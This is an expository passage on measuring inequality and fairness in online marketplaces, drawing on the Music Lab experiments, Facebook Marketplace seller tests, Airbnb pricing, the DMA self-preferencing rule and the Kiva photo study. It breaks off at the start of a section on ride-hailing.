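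The site randomly assigned 20% of visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest equally among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. These counts all started at zero. Each world had about 700 participants and the independent group about 1,400. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors in the eight worlds saw the songs listed by number of downloads, while the independent group saw them listed in random order.

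Members of the independent group had no information about one another's choices. They were assigned at random, so their tastes were similar to everyone else's on average. Their downloads therefore estimate each song's market share without social influence. One independent group is enough because each member's choice is a separate piece of evidence. In the other worlds, an early download can influence hundreds of later ones, so the experiment needed eight worlds because each counts as a single observation of how the market can turn out.

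In both experiments, all eight worlds had a higher Gini coefficient than the independent group. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the coefficients from the original data before repeating the experiment with language models. The Gini coefficient was 0.187 without download counts. It was 0.153 higher when participants saw the counts and 0.311 higher when the songs were also sorted by popularity, which implies coefficients of roughly 0.34 and 0.50.

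Chance explains little of that increase. Chance alone gives a smaller sample a higher Gini, so Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group in half to match the size of the other worlds. In the first experiment, each half made about 16 downloads per song. By the formula given earlier, 48 equally good songs with that many downloads would have a Gini of about 0.14. Most of the independent group's inequality could therefore be due to chance, but each of the other worlds had a similar number of downloads and a much higher Gini.

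The Gini coefficient doesn't show whether the same songs were the most popular in every world, so Salganik and colleagues also measured unpredictability, the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. If a song has 5% of downloads in one world, 3% in another and 1% in a third, the differences are 2, 2 and 4 points, which average 2.7 points. They averaged this over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. Unpredictability was significantly higher between social-influence worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and higher in the second experiment than in the first. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

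Hashemi and colleagues report that a song's share in the independent group correlated with its share in the other worlds at 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.56 in the second. In the second experiment, the choices of the first 30 participants in a world predicted later downloads better than the independent group did, with a correlation of 0.72.

In the second experiment, the worlds showed counts and put popular songs at the top, while the independent group had neither feature, so comparing them gives only the combined effect of the two. Hashemi and colleagues found strong position bias among the participants even when the order was random. The researchers also recruited for the first two experiments from different parts of a website instead of assigning people at random, so the share of women rose from 36% in the first to 74% in the second. A third experiment, with 2,930 people from an entirely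 different pool, gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the mix of participants mattered much.

The benchmark is also an estimate. An average song had 2.1% of the roughly 1,600 downloads in the first independent group, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Such estimates are precise enough to compare whole markets but not to rank two songs of similar quality.

### When one seller's gain is another's loss

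The Music Lab worlds were separate, so nothing that happened in one could affect another. On a real platform, sellers in an experiment usually compete for the same buyers, which causes interference. Sellers who receive the change (treated sellers) take sales from those who don't, so comparing the two groups exaggerates the benefit.

Suppose 1,200 people visit Market A, where leaving without buying has a weight of 12. Half of them buy, so the six sellers average 100 sales each. The platform now gives sellers 2, 4 and 6 a smiling photo that doubles their weight. The table shows average sales per seller.

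| | Sellers 2, 4 and 6 | Sellers 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody smiles | 100 | 100 |
| Sellers 2, 4 and 6 smile | 160 | 80 |
| Everyone smiles | 133 | 133 |

During the test, the treated sellers average 80 more sales than the others. But if every seller smiled, each would gain only 33 on average, so the simple comparison overstates the gain by a factor of 2.4. It includes the 20 sales that each untreated seller lost, and it leaves out the competition that treated sellers would face if their rivals smiled too. If every visitor had to buy, giving all sellers a smile would bring no extra sales, but the test would still show a large gain.

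The test correctly measures the smile's effect on a seller's weight. The smile doubles that weight, and treated sellers sell twice as much as untreated sellers of equal appeal. An analyst with a good choice model can use this ratio to compute the benchmark. However, the gap between the groups does not measure the gain from giving every seller the feature.

### Facebook Marketplace's merged rankings

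Facebook had this problem when it wanted to help first-time sellers on Marketplace, its site for local buying and selling. In *A Counterfactual Framework for Seller-Side A/B Testing on Marketplaces*, Ha-Thuc, Dutta and colleagues (2020) explain that boosting new sellers in a random 1% of accounts lifts their items above everyone else's. When the platform later boosts all new sellers, the same items fall again because they compete with other boosted items.

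For every request, the system ranks all the items twice, once by the current rule and once by the new rule. It places treated sellers' items in their positions from the new ranking, where they would be after the launch, and the comparison group's items in their positions from the current one. It fills the remaining places from the current ranking before the launch and from the new one afterwards.

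Suppose the current rule ranks five items P, Q, R, S, T. Items S and T come from new sellers, and the new rule would boost them, giving the order S, T, P, Q, R. If only T's seller is in the treated group, an ordinary test could move T to first place. Facebook's system puts T second, where it would be if S were boosted too, and shows P, T, Q, R, S.

Occasionally, a treated item and a comparison item would take the same place in a list, so the system moves one of them down. When each group contains 1% of sellers, fewer than 1% of top-ten lists contain items from both groups, and most of those lists have no such conflict.

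Ha-Thuc and colleagues tested a rule that moved as many as four items from new sellers into places three to six. The items had to come from the top 40 and from sellers who had received no messages in the past day. Halfway through the experiment, Facebook launched the rule for the other 98% of sellers. The share of sellers who received at least one message a day was about 2.5% higher in the treated group both before and after the launch, and the total number of messages did not change significantly. Two stronger versions, which drew on the top 100 items, reduced the number of messages. A separate experiment on buyers gave consistent results for all three versions.

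The design fixes an item's position but not the items around it. In the example, buyers compare T with P and Q during the test, but after the launch they would see S, the other new seller's item, just above T. If S and T are both second-hand bicycles, T may get fewer messages after the launch even though it is still in second place. The consistent results suggest that this mattered little for a mild boost. It could matter more for a change that puts many close substitutes side by side.

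### The double diagonal estimator

Platforms can also randomise both buyers and sellers. In the smile example, suppose half of the 1,200 visitors see the new photos of sellers 2, 4 and 6, and the other half see the old ones. The sales are then as follows.

| | Sellers 2, 4 and 6 | Sellers 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 visitors who see the new photos | 240 | 120 |
| 600 visitors who see the old photos | 150 | 150 |

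If every visitor saw every seller smile, total sales would rise from 600 to 800, a true gain of 200. The standard estimator for this design scales the 240 sales in which both sides are treated up to the whole market, then subtracts the other 420 sales, scaled in the same way. This gives 240/0.25 − 420/0.75 = 400, twice the true gain.

Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, propose comparing all the sales of treated sellers with all the sales of untreated ones:

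(*Q*₁₁ + *Q*₀₁)/*α* − (*Q*₁₀ + *Q*₀₀)/(1 − *α*).

The first subscript shows whether the buyers are treated and the second whether the sellers are, and *α* is the fraction of sellers treated. Here the result is 390/0.5 − 270/0.5 = 240, which is much closer to 200 because two errors partly cancel out. Competition between the two groups of sellers inflates the estimate, but half of the visitors see treated sellers without their smiles, which lowers it.

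The two errors don't always balance. If only 20% of visitors saw the new photos, the same formula would give 96, less than half the true gain. Chawla and Syrgkanis found a similar pattern in simulations of 40 markets, where a booked listing is unavailable until it returns to the market. When the experiment treated half of each side, their estimator's median error was 20.5% of the true effect, against 117.1% for the standard estimator. When it treated 20% of each side, which they consider perhaps more realistic, the median errors were 66.5% and 189.3%. In that setting, their estimator was the most accurate of the six in 36 of the 40 markets, but an error of two-thirds is too large for most decisions.

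They also proved that, in a simplified market with a small positive effect, their estimator always underestimates the effect and the standard one always overestimates it, so the true effect lies between the two estimates. This isn't guaranteed in other cases, and in the smile example both estimates are too high.

The method has another limitation for questions of fairness: it estimates total bookings, a measure of efficiency, and not who receives them. In a simulated market where the change helped one type of listing and hurt another, its error was 44.5%, compared with 34.5% for the standard estimator.

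### Airbnb's pricing algorithm

A study of Airbnb shows how much the conclusion can depend on which hosts are compared. In 2015, the company introduced an algorithm that adjusts a host's nightly price to demand, and hosts could choose whether to use it. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (Zhang, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) used this introduction to estimate the algorithm's effect on the incomes of Black and white hosts.

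Before the algorithm, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties in similar places. Hosts who adopted it charged 5.7% less per night on average but earned 8.6% more per day, which implies about 15% more nights booked. Among adopters, the revenue gap between white and Black hosts shrank by 71.3%. But Black hosts were significantly less likely to adopt the algorithm, and the gap across all hosts grew.

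Both results can be true at once. Suppose the algorithm adds $15 a day to a Black adopter's revenue and $10 to a white adopter's, but only 20% of Black hosts use it, compared with 40% of white hosts. Averaged over all hosts in each group, the gain is $3 for Black hosts and $4 for white hosts. The revenue gap therefore narrows by $5 among adopters but widens by $1 among all hosts, so whether the algorithm appears to reduce inequality depends on which hosts are counted.

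The algorithm's recommended prices didn't depend on the host's race. But if guests respond differently to the prices of Black and white hosts, the most profitable price also differs for the two groups. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues argue that ignoring race may therefore lead to worse prices, especially for Black hosts.

Because hosts chose whether to adopt the algorithm, these estimates depend on the assumption that, without it, adopters' revenue would have changed in the same way as that of similar hosts who didn't adopt. A host who renovated the flat while adopting the algorithm would violate this assumption. Adopters also cut their prices and may have taken bookings from neighbours who didn't adopt, a problem known as interference. If so, comparing the two groups overstates the gain from adopting.

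### Does a platform favour its own products?

Amazon sells its own products alongside those of other sellers and decides how to rank them. The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from others. To enforce this rule, a regulator has to decide what "similar" means. The feature in this case is whether the platform owns the product.

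In *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. In one, the analyst compares products with the same features (price, reviews and delivery time) and checks whether the platform's own products rank higher. This test is simple and transparent, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

Suppose two memory sticks look identical in the data, but buyers trust the platform's brand more. If ranked first, the platform's product would sell to 6% of viewers and the rival's to 4%. Ranking the platform's product first then looks like favouritism to an analyst who compares features, even though it produces the most sales. Comparing features can also miss favouritism. If a platform gives a large boost to anything shipped from its own warehouses, and almost all of its own products qualify, ownership makes no difference to rank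 among products with the same shipping. Comparing features therefore shows no favouritism, but the boost may be a disguised way for the platform to favour itself, using shipping as a proxy, a feature that partly reveals who owns the product.

The other kind of test is based on outcomes. The analyst estimates how well each product would sell in each position, then checks whether the platform's products rank higher than others with the same expected sales. Haupt builds on this approach. His definition lets ownership influence a product's rank only through an accurate estimate of what buyers would do. The platform with the trusted brand meets this definition, but the one with the warehouse boost doesn't if the boost exceeds shipping's effect on sales.

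A product's sales are hard to estimate in positions it rarely occupies. Past data aren't enough, because the platform chose the product's past positions. Haupt prefers to randomise the ranking for a tiny fraction of searches, such as 0.01%, which would still be 10,000 searches a day on a site with 100 million. He also proposes using features closely tied to ownership in the sales estimate but not directly in the ranking rule.

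An outcome-based test is the better way to judge whether a ranking serves buyers today, but it doesn't correct for the effects of past favouritism. If a platform put its own products first for years, they will have collected more reviews and may now sell better in any given position. A ranking that kept them on top would then pass the test. A regulator who wants to undo that advantage needs a benchmark that also removes the extra reviews, which requires a model of how the products gained them.

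### Responses that a fixed model leaves out

A simulation that changes one feature and keeps everything else the same gives, at best, the immediate effect. Sellers and buyers may then react.

Sellers can change their prices. If smiles stopped mattering in Market B, sellers 5 and 6 might cut prices to win back customers. If that raised their weights from 3 to 4 each, their combined share of sales would be 57.1% instead of the benchmark's 50%. The bottom third's share would then be 14.3% instead of 16.7%, and the Gini would be 0.286 instead of 0.222.

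New sellers can also enter the marketplace. Facebook's rule gives boosted places to at most four items per list. If the boost attracted twice as many new sellers, each would get about half as many of those places, and a test on the original sellers would have overestimated the effect of the launch.

Ha-Thuc and colleagues warn that sellers who do badly, especially new ones, may leave. Departures distort both the Gini and the distance from the benchmark. Suppose sellers 1 and 2 left Market B because of the smile's effect. The distance from the benchmark is then 15 points among the four who remain, but 25 points against a benchmark that includes the two who left.

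Buyers also change their behaviour. In the Music Lab, early favourites lost some of their advantage over time. Hashemi and colleagues found that in 15 of 16 worlds, downloads in the second half were closer to the independent group's ranking than those in the first half. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second. A short test would therefore have exaggerated the lasting effect of early popularity. However, in *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

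A short test can also underestimate a feature's effect. If a platform hides profile photos for a week, sellers who smiled in theirs will keep the reviews that their smiles helped them earn, so the test will miss the part of the effect that comes through those reviews.

Changing the feature across a whole city for a year would capture most of these reactions, since sellers could reprice, join or leave. But few platforms operate in many cities that are similar and isolated from one another. Ha-Thuc and colleagues consider such tests almost infeasible for sites like Airbnb, where a guest in Asia may book a house in Europe. The usual compromise is to estimate the immediate effect, then recompute the benchmark under several plausible assumptions about prices, entry and exit.

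## Three measures applied to one market: the Kiva study

Athey and colleagues released their study of Kiva in September 2022 and were still revising it in June 2026. In both versions they ask whether a platform can influence borrowers' profile photos to spread loans more evenly without driving lenders away. In 2022 they judged simulated policies by the Gini coefficient, the bottom third's market share and a benchmark in which photo style has no effect. In 2026 they rely on the Gini coefficient and the gap between men and women.

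### Who gets funded on Kiva

A lender on Kiva usually starts from a page of campaigns, each with a photo of the borrower, a line about the purpose of the loan and the amount still needed. Local microcredit agencies vet the borrowers. The data cover 420,908 campaigns from 2006 to 2016. The average loan is $800, takes 13 days to fund and comes from about 17 lenders.

Campaigns raise $108 a day on average in the 2026 version and $124 in the 2022 version. The 2022 data include campaigns that raised up to $8,750 a day, while the 2026 version caps the top 3% at $756. The cap keeps a few extreme campaigns from dominating the averages, but it also lowers any Gini coefficient computed from the capped figures.

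An average week had 450 active campaigns. In every week, the bottom third collected far less than a third of the money. The 2026 version still reports this share for the real data but no longer uses it to compare policies.

Men raise $30 a day less than women, older borrowers $57 less than younger ones, and Black borrowers $12 less than others. These gaps are large next to the average of $108 a day, but even if half of all borrowers were men, the $30 gender gap would account for only about 1% of the variance in daily fundraising. Closing it would therefore hardly change a measure of inequality across all borrowers.

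The gender labels come from an image-recognition program, and they are unreliable. In an audit of 2,300 photos, human annotators labelled 29% of the borrowers as male. The program labelled nearly all of these men correctly, but it also labelled 32% of the women as male. If the audited photos are typical, about 44% of the "men" in the data are women. The measured gender gap would be little more than half the true one, assuming that the mislabelled women raise as much as other women.

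### Style, funding and repayment

Women smile in 77% of their photos and men in 33%. Men also use more body-shots, photos in which the borrower's body fills much of the frame. If lenders like smiles and dislike body-shots, these differences add to whatever disadvantage men already have.

Athey and colleagues first checked whether style predicts funding. A model that uses only style features has a squared prediction error 23% lower than one that predicts the average for everyone, and a model with every available variable has an error 35% lower. Some styles appear mainly in particular countries or trades, so the style-only model also picks up differences between those places and businesses, and the 23% doesn't measure how much of the variation photos cause.

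To isolate the effect of one feature, the researchers combined a model of how much money a campaign raises with a model of how likely its photo is to have the feature. The combined estimate is correct if either model is, provided that the data include everything that affects both the feature and the money raised. In the 2026 version, a smile adds about $12 a day. In the 2022 version, three alternative models give a smile an effect that is also positive but smaller, between $2 and $9, and a body-shot a negative effect, between −$4 and −$8.

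The image recognition program also makes errors. It misses 29% of smiles and detects a smile in 26% of the photos without one. To correct for this, the researchers deliberately added more errors, recorded how the estimate changed, and extrapolated back to a program that makes no errors. The estimated effect of a smile fell from $12 to $4 as errors increased, and the extrapolated value was $35. This correction nearly triples the estimate and depends heavily on the curve chosen for the extrapolation, so it is better evidence that $12 is too low than that $35 is right. The method was unstable for gender, and the researchers advise caution.

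They then split each gap between types into parts. In the regression behind this breakdown, men raise $26.72 a day less than women, and style accounts for $3.70 of that, or 14%. The gap grows to $32.64 after adjusting for all the variables, so some of men's other characteristics work in their favour. Style accounts for a larger share of the gap for some other groups, including $18.88 of the $39.87 gap for older borrowers and $12.81 of the $15.52 gap for those whom the program classifies as Indian.

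The finding that style doesn't predict repayment comes from data in which borrowers repaid 95% of the loans in full. A model that assigns everyone the same risk has a squared error of 0.047, and adding style features lowers it to 0.046, a difference no larger than the standard error. None of the other variables improved the predictions either. With so few defaults among borrowers whom agencies had already screened, there may be little left to predict. Lenders could also mistake a smile for a sign of reliability.

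Lenders may also favour smiles because of the first impressions they create. The researchers used a model trained on about a million ratings of faces to predict how viewers would judge the same person with and without a smile. Smiling raised the predicted scores for happiness, trustworthiness and being outgoing by roughly one standard deviation each. These are predictions of how American internet users would judge the faces, not measurements of what Kiva's lenders thought.

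### Photos that differ in one feature

A real borrower who smiles may also have better lighting, a different pose and a more appealing business, so Athey and colleagues ran experiments with artificial photos. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The trained network represents each photo as a list of numbers. Changing those numbers in the direction associated with smiling adds a smile while keeping the face, pose and setting the same. For features this method handled badly, such as body-shots and sunglasses, they used ordinary image editing.

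The first experiment ran in December 2021 with 410 people from Prolific, a site that recruits survey participants. The researchers made eight versions of each of 20 photos, covering every combination of male or female, smiling or not, and body-shot or not. Each participant saw six pairs of campaigns and chose one from each pair, giving 2,460 choices. The researchers registered the experiment after it ended, in September 2022, so the registration doesn't show that they had settled on their analysis in advance.

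The second experiment, which Athey and colleagues registered in November 2024, varied age, dark hair, glasses and sunglasses. Each of the 436 participants saw eight artificial pairs and one pair of real Kiva borrowers, and knew that the researchers would lend $10 to a real borrower of the participant's choice. This gave participants a reason to take the choice seriously, though they weren't risking their own money.

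| Feature | Coefficient | Chosen against the same profile without it |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.298 | 57% |
| Male | −0.385 | 40% |
| Body-shot | −0.191 | 45% |
| Glasses | −0.244 | 44% |
| Sunglasses | −0.430 | 39% |

Age and dark hair made little difference. The body-shot result is weaker than the others because it lost statistical significance once the analysis included participants' own characteristics.

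In the terms of the six-seller example, a smile multiplies a borrower's weight by e^0.298, or 1.35, and being a man multiplies it by 0.68. A smiling woman therefore has about twice the weight of an otherwise identical man who doesn't smile, and a smile alone has the same effect in Market B.

We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much of the gender gap comes from smiling. If women smile in 77% of photos and men in 33%, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the average man's weight is 60% of the average woman's. If everyone smiled, his weight would be 68% of hers. Most of the gap would remain, because participants preferred women even when the photos were otherwise the same.

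### A simulated market of 22 campaigns

The experiments measure choices between two campaigns, but platform operators want to know what happens across a whole market, so Athey and colleagues simulated one. The algorithm from the 2022 version works as follows.

1. It draws 22 campaigns, each with a basic appeal taken from the estimates for the experimental photos.
2. It gives each borrower a gender, and then a smile and a body-shot or neither, with probabilities that depend on the campaign's appeal and the borrower's gender. This preserves the link between type and style.
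3. It applies a policy, which can change the photos, the number of campaigns on display, or each campaign's chance of being among them.
4. It draws the campaigns that a lender will see and adds the option of not lending.
5. It draws the lender's tastes and a random term for each option, and the lender takes the option with the highest total.

Lenders normally see ten campaigns, although the algorithm printed in 2022 draws eleven. The random term's distribution makes each option's chance of being chosen proportional to its weight, as in the six-seller market. Efficiency is the fraction of lenders who fund someone. The 2022 graphs plot the fraction who don't, so a lower point means a more efficient market.

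The measures cover all 22 campaigns, including any that few lenders see. This matters because several of the policies work by changing which campaigns are displayed.

The simulated Gini coefficient is calculated from the number of lenders who choose each campaign, not from dollars per day, so it isn't comparable with the weekly figures from the real data. Chance also raises it. For the Gini and the bottom third's share, each point on the 2022 graphs averages 100 simulations of 500 lenders. If 64% of the lenders fund someone, campaigns get an average of about 15 loans each, and even 22 identical campaigns would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.15 by chance. Averaging over more simulations wouldn't remove this effect, because chance raises the coefficient in each simulation.

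### The 2022 version and its benchmark

To build the benchmark, Athey and colleagues gave every borrower a smile and no body-shot, and kept the fraction of lenders who fund someone at its original level. They then compared the policies with the benchmark on separate graphs for the Gini coefficient, the bottom third's share and gender. The gender graph shows the share of lenders who chose a man, adjusted for how many men were in the pool, which apparently makes 50% the point of parity.

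Without any policy, men's adjusted share was about 25%, so the average woman attracted three times as many lenders as the average man. In the benchmark, men's share was about 30%, and the average woman attracted 2.3 times as many. Removing the effect of style therefore moved men's share about a fifth of the way to parity. This is close to the 14% of the gender gap that style accounts for in the real data, though the two figures come from different methods and don't measure quite the same thing.

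Under one simulated policy, called partial compliance, Kiva advises borrowers to smile and avoid body-shots, and 75% of those who need the advice follow it. Men would then smile in 83% of photos and women in 94%, so the difference would shrink from 44 percentage points to 11. The policy helps men more because more of them need the advice. It also makes the average campaign more attractive, so more lenders fund a campaign. In the simulations, the policy improved both fairness and efficiency.

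Two other policies, "low-type support" and "hybrid", changed borrowers' chances of being displayed. Low-type support favours borrowers whose type lenders like less. Both policies went past parity, so that men did better than women. Under the hybrid policy, men's adjusted share rose above 84%, so the average man attracted more than five times as many lenders as the average woman. The original gap was three to one in women's favour.

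The benchmark is most useful here. On the gender graph, the market without any policy is five points below the benchmark, while the hybrid policy is more than 54 points above it. Someone who objects to style deciding who gets a loan should therefore prefer no policy to the hybrid one. Looking only at the general spread of outcomes could lead to the opposite conclusion, because the researchers report that the hybrid policy, like partial compliance, moved some borrowers from low outcomes to moderate ones. It also raised efficiency moderately.

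The evidence for that movement is weaker than it looks, however. The researchers plotted new amounts drawn from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of income follows a bell curve, rather than the simulated dollar amounts. They chose the distribution's spread to reproduce the percentage change in the Gini coefficient, then scaled all the amounts up by the change in efficiency. Lorenz curves never cross in this family of distributions, so a lower Gini coefficient always means a larger share for the bottom third. That share is 5.5% at a Gini coefficient of 0.59 and 2.1% at 0.74, whatever caused the change. The histograms therefore restate the Gini coefficient in dollars, but they can't show who gained.

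The bottom third on the graph of market shares is also a weak check on these policies. The researchers chose this group by its outcomes in the simulations, so its members can change from one policy to the next.

### The 2026 version and its gender gap

The earlier version already plotted the gender comparison beside the other measures, but by June 2026 it had replaced the bottom third's share and the benchmark in the assessment of policies. The wording also changed, from "fairness" in Athey and colleagues' 2022 abstract to "reducing disparities" in the abstract of their March 2025 revision. The later abstract mentions the long-term health of the marketplace and the organisation's mission as possible reasons for reducing disparities.

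| Policy | What the platform does | Result in the 2026 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shows each lender ten campaigns | Gini about 0.59, efficiency about 0.64 |
| Promote attractive photos | Shows campaigns with favoured photos more often | Gini rises to 0.74 |
| Advise borrowers | Encourages them to take such photos | Gini falls, efficiency rises |
| Restrict competition | Shows each lender five campaigns | Gini and efficiency both fall |
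| Support men | Always includes men among the campaigns shown | Gini changes little, gender gap narrows strongly |

Promoting attractive photos increases inequality because it shows more lenders the photos that lenders already prefer. If a ranking doubled the weights of sellers 5 and 6 in Market B, who already benefit from their smiles, the market's Gini coefficient would rise from 0.370 to 0.489. On Kiva, the promoted borrowers would mostly be women. If there were equal numbers of men and women, about 70% of smiling photos would belong to women.

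Advice uses the same preference as promotion but reduces inequality, because borrowers who already smile gain nothing from being told to, while the others catch up. Both encourage lenders to fund people with attractive photos, so a platform that tracked only the number of loans could easily choose promotion, which makes outcomes more unequal.

The policy of showing fewer campaigns gives weaker campaigns more chances to compete without the strongest ones. When lenders see many campaigns, the strongest are usually on the list and take most of the loans. A shorter list leaves them out more often. If each buyer in Market A saw only two of the six sellers, chosen at random, the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.222 to 0.136, and the bottom third's share would rise from 16.7% to 22.2%.

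With a shorter list, more lenders find nothing they like. If all campaigns were identical and 64% of lenders funded one from a list of ten, only 47% would fund one from a list of five. The simulation's campaigns are unequal, so this isn't an estimate of its result, but it shows why fewer lenders fund a loan. Some borrowers therefore get a larger share of a smaller total number of loans.

Supporting men shows most clearly that a policy can close the gap between two groups without reducing inequality among individuals. Suppose sellers 1, 3 and 4 in Market A are men, who average 1.67 sales, and the others are women, who average 2.33. If a policy makes sellers 4 and 6 swap sales, both groups average 2, but the Gini coefficient is still 0.222 and the bottom third still has 16.7% of sales. On Kiva, guaranteeing places to men takes lenders from women, but some borrowers in each group remain much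 more popular than others.

Which policy looks best therefore depends on the concern. Someone worried about gender discrimination would choose to support men, a policy that looks almost useless when measured by the Gini coefficient. Someone worried about how thinly the money is spread might accept shorter lists, unless the loss of lenders mattered more. According to the 2026 version, advice is the only one of the four policies that both lowers disparity and raises efficiency.

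The revised version also describes what Athey and colleagues call "marketplace feedback effects". If more borrowers smile, lenders who particularly value smiles are more likely to find someone to fund. The group of active lenders grows, but it also includes more people who care about photos, which could disadvantage a borrower who doesn't follow the advice. Shorter lists also shift the active group towards lenders who are selective about photos, but enlarge it less. The other two policies have only modest effects on who lends.

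### How far the simulations can be trusted

The participants in the experiments had given to charity within the past year and were fluent in English, so they resembled Kiva's lenders in some respects. But they probably weren't Kiva lenders, and they compared two campaigns chosen for them instead of browsing a site. The main features have effects in the same direction in the real data, but the effects are larger in the experiments. This agreement is good evidence that lenders favour smiles and women, but much weaker evidence for the size of any policy's effect.

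The simulations' ranking of the policies is more reliable than any figure for the number of loans gained or lost. The simulations need a value for how attractive it is to fund nobody, and the experiments can't supply one because participants had to pick one campaign from every pair. When the researchers reran the 2026 simulations with coefficients corrected for errors in image recognition, the policies kept the same order, but efficiency was roughly 97–99% under all of them, compared with 64% in the main baseline. When nearly everyone already lends, a policy has almost no room to raise efficiency.

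The simulated lenders are also too alike. The algorithm draws each one's taste for smiles from a bell curve centred on the estimated coefficient, with the standard error as its standard deviation. A standard error measures how uncertain the estimated average is, not how much people differ. With a coefficient of 0.298 and a standard error of 0.074, almost no simulated lender dislikes smiles, though plenty of real people might. Quadrupling the number of participants would halve the standard error and make the simulated lenders even more alike, even if real tastes were just as varied. This particularly weakens the results on feedback effects, which depend on differences between lenders.

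The 75% compliance rate is an assumption, applied equally to men and women. If 75% of unsmiling women followed the advice but only 25% of unsmiling men did, women would smile in 94% of photos and men in 50%, the same 44-point difference as without any advice. Unequal adoption caused a similar problem with Airbnb's pricing algorithm.

Each simulated lender funds at most one campaign, and the algorithm as published sets no limit on how many lenders can choose the same one. On Kiva, a campaign normally closes once it has raised the full loan, so a popular borrower gets the money sooner but doesn't get more than requested, and later lenders have to choose someone else. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates how much more the most attractive campaigns can raise than the others. It also leaves out any change in who applies for loans.

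A smaller problem is that the 2022 formula for the Gini coefficient has *n* in the denominator instead of *n*². With 22 campaigns, the printed formula gives 22 times the correct value, so a coefficient of 0.59 would come out at about 13. This is presumably a misprint, not a calculation error, and the 2026 version prints the formula correctly.

Athey and colleagues present the simulations as a way to choose which policies to test in a randomised experiment. Advice on photos is the obvious candidate, but advising only some borrowers would cause interference between the two groups. Kiva could instead advise every borrower in some countries and none in others, although some interference would remain because some lenders choose between borrowers in different countries.

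## Fairness when buyers count too

The bottom third of sellers by prior appeal has three times the market share in Market D that it has in Market A, and the Gini coefficient is the same in both. Suppose a purchase is worth as much to the buyer as the seller's appeal, so buying from seller 1 is worth 1 and buying from seller 6 is worth 3. The average purchase is worth 2.33 in Market A but only 1.67 in Market D. Buyers get 29% less value in Market D, but neither measure is worse there because both use only the sellers' sales.

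Buyers can also end up worse off when the Gini falls. If all six sellers had equal sales, the Gini would be 0 and the average purchase would be worth 2, which is 14% less than in Market A. If everyone bought from sellers 5 and 6, the Gini would be 0.667 and the average purchase would be worth 3. In this example, the highest possible average value per purchase at a Gini of *G* is 2 + 1.5*G*, so lowering the Gini by 0.1 lowers that maximum by 0.15. Market A reaches the maximum for its Gini, while Market D is well below it.

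### Four ways to count both sides

An analyst can report each side separately. *Ridesourcing platforms thrive on socio-economic inequality* simulates ride-hailing in a city modelled on Amsterdam, with 75,000 travellers and 2,500 job seekers. It tracks travellers' waits, drivers' income and the platform's profit, and measures welfare separately for travellers and drivers. Separate figures let readers judge the trade-off themselves, but the analyst still has to choose which figures to report. An average wait, for example, gives a minute saved in the centre the same weight as a minute saved on the outskirts, where people may already wait longest.

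A platform can also guarantee one side a minimum and then do as well as it can for the other. If the average purchase has to be worth at least 2.5, the lowest possible Gini is 0.333. Buyers have absolute priority until the average reaches 2.5, and the platform gives no weight to any further gain to them. If it guarantees sellers a minimum instead, sellers get that priority.

Weights let gains on one side make up for losses on the other. The score could be the average value of a purchase minus *c* times the Gini, where *c* is how much average value the analyst would give up to lower the Gini by 1. Because the trade-off in the example is a straight line, the score is highest when every buyer goes to sellers 5 and 6 if *c* is below 1.5, and when sales are equal if *c* is above 1.5. Two analysts who chose 1.4 and 1.6 would therefore recommend opposite extremes, even though their weights are similar.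 The recommendation is less sensitive to *c* when the trade-off is curved.

The remaining option is to plot the Pareto front, which is every combination in which neither side can gain without the other losing. This requires the weakest value judgement, that a gain for one side is good if the other loses nothing. It rules out Market D but doesn't establish whether Market A or equal sales is better.

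The front also depends on what the axes measure. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, compared ways of recommending music. When the Gini of exposure was 0.5 or lower, their own method served listeners better than the others at the same level of inequality. When they measured inequality by the standard deviation, a rival method that directly minimises it did best.

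Do and colleagues object to putting inequality on an axis for buyers at all. The number of places in the lists fixes total exposure, so one provider's loss is always another's gain. Buyers' total benefit isn't fixed, and a platform can make buyers more equal by giving the best-served ones worse recommendations, which is levelling down. They instead maximise

(1 − *λ*) Σ *ψ*(buyer's benefit) + *λ* Σ *ψ*(provider's exposure),

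where *λ* is the weight on providers and *ψ* is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a logarithm. A gain therefore counts for more if it goes to someone who has little. Do and colleagues proved that no other ranking can improve on the result for one side, at any point of its generalised Lorenz curve, without making some point worse on one of the two curves. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) describes this as Pareto efficiency applied to whole curves instead of single scores.

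The shape of *ψ* is also a value judgement, and some choices can greatly reduce the total benefit. In a test with 13,000 Twitter users whom the system recommended to one another, giving strong priority to the worst off raised the combined benefit of the bottom tenth from 120 to 280 but lowered the total for all users from about 17,000 to 6,400.

### Ride-hailing: matching rules and drivers' income

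In ride-hailing, passengers want a nearby car, and drivers want enough paid trips to make a living. *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* simulates drivers who are all equally good and work the same 40-hour week, to isolate the effect of the matching rule. Taxis move around a grid of 100-metre blocks at 10 metres a second, and passengers give up if no car accepts within five minutes. The basic rule sends the nearest free taxi within 1 km. Drivers earn $2 a trip plus $1 per kilometre, minus fuel.

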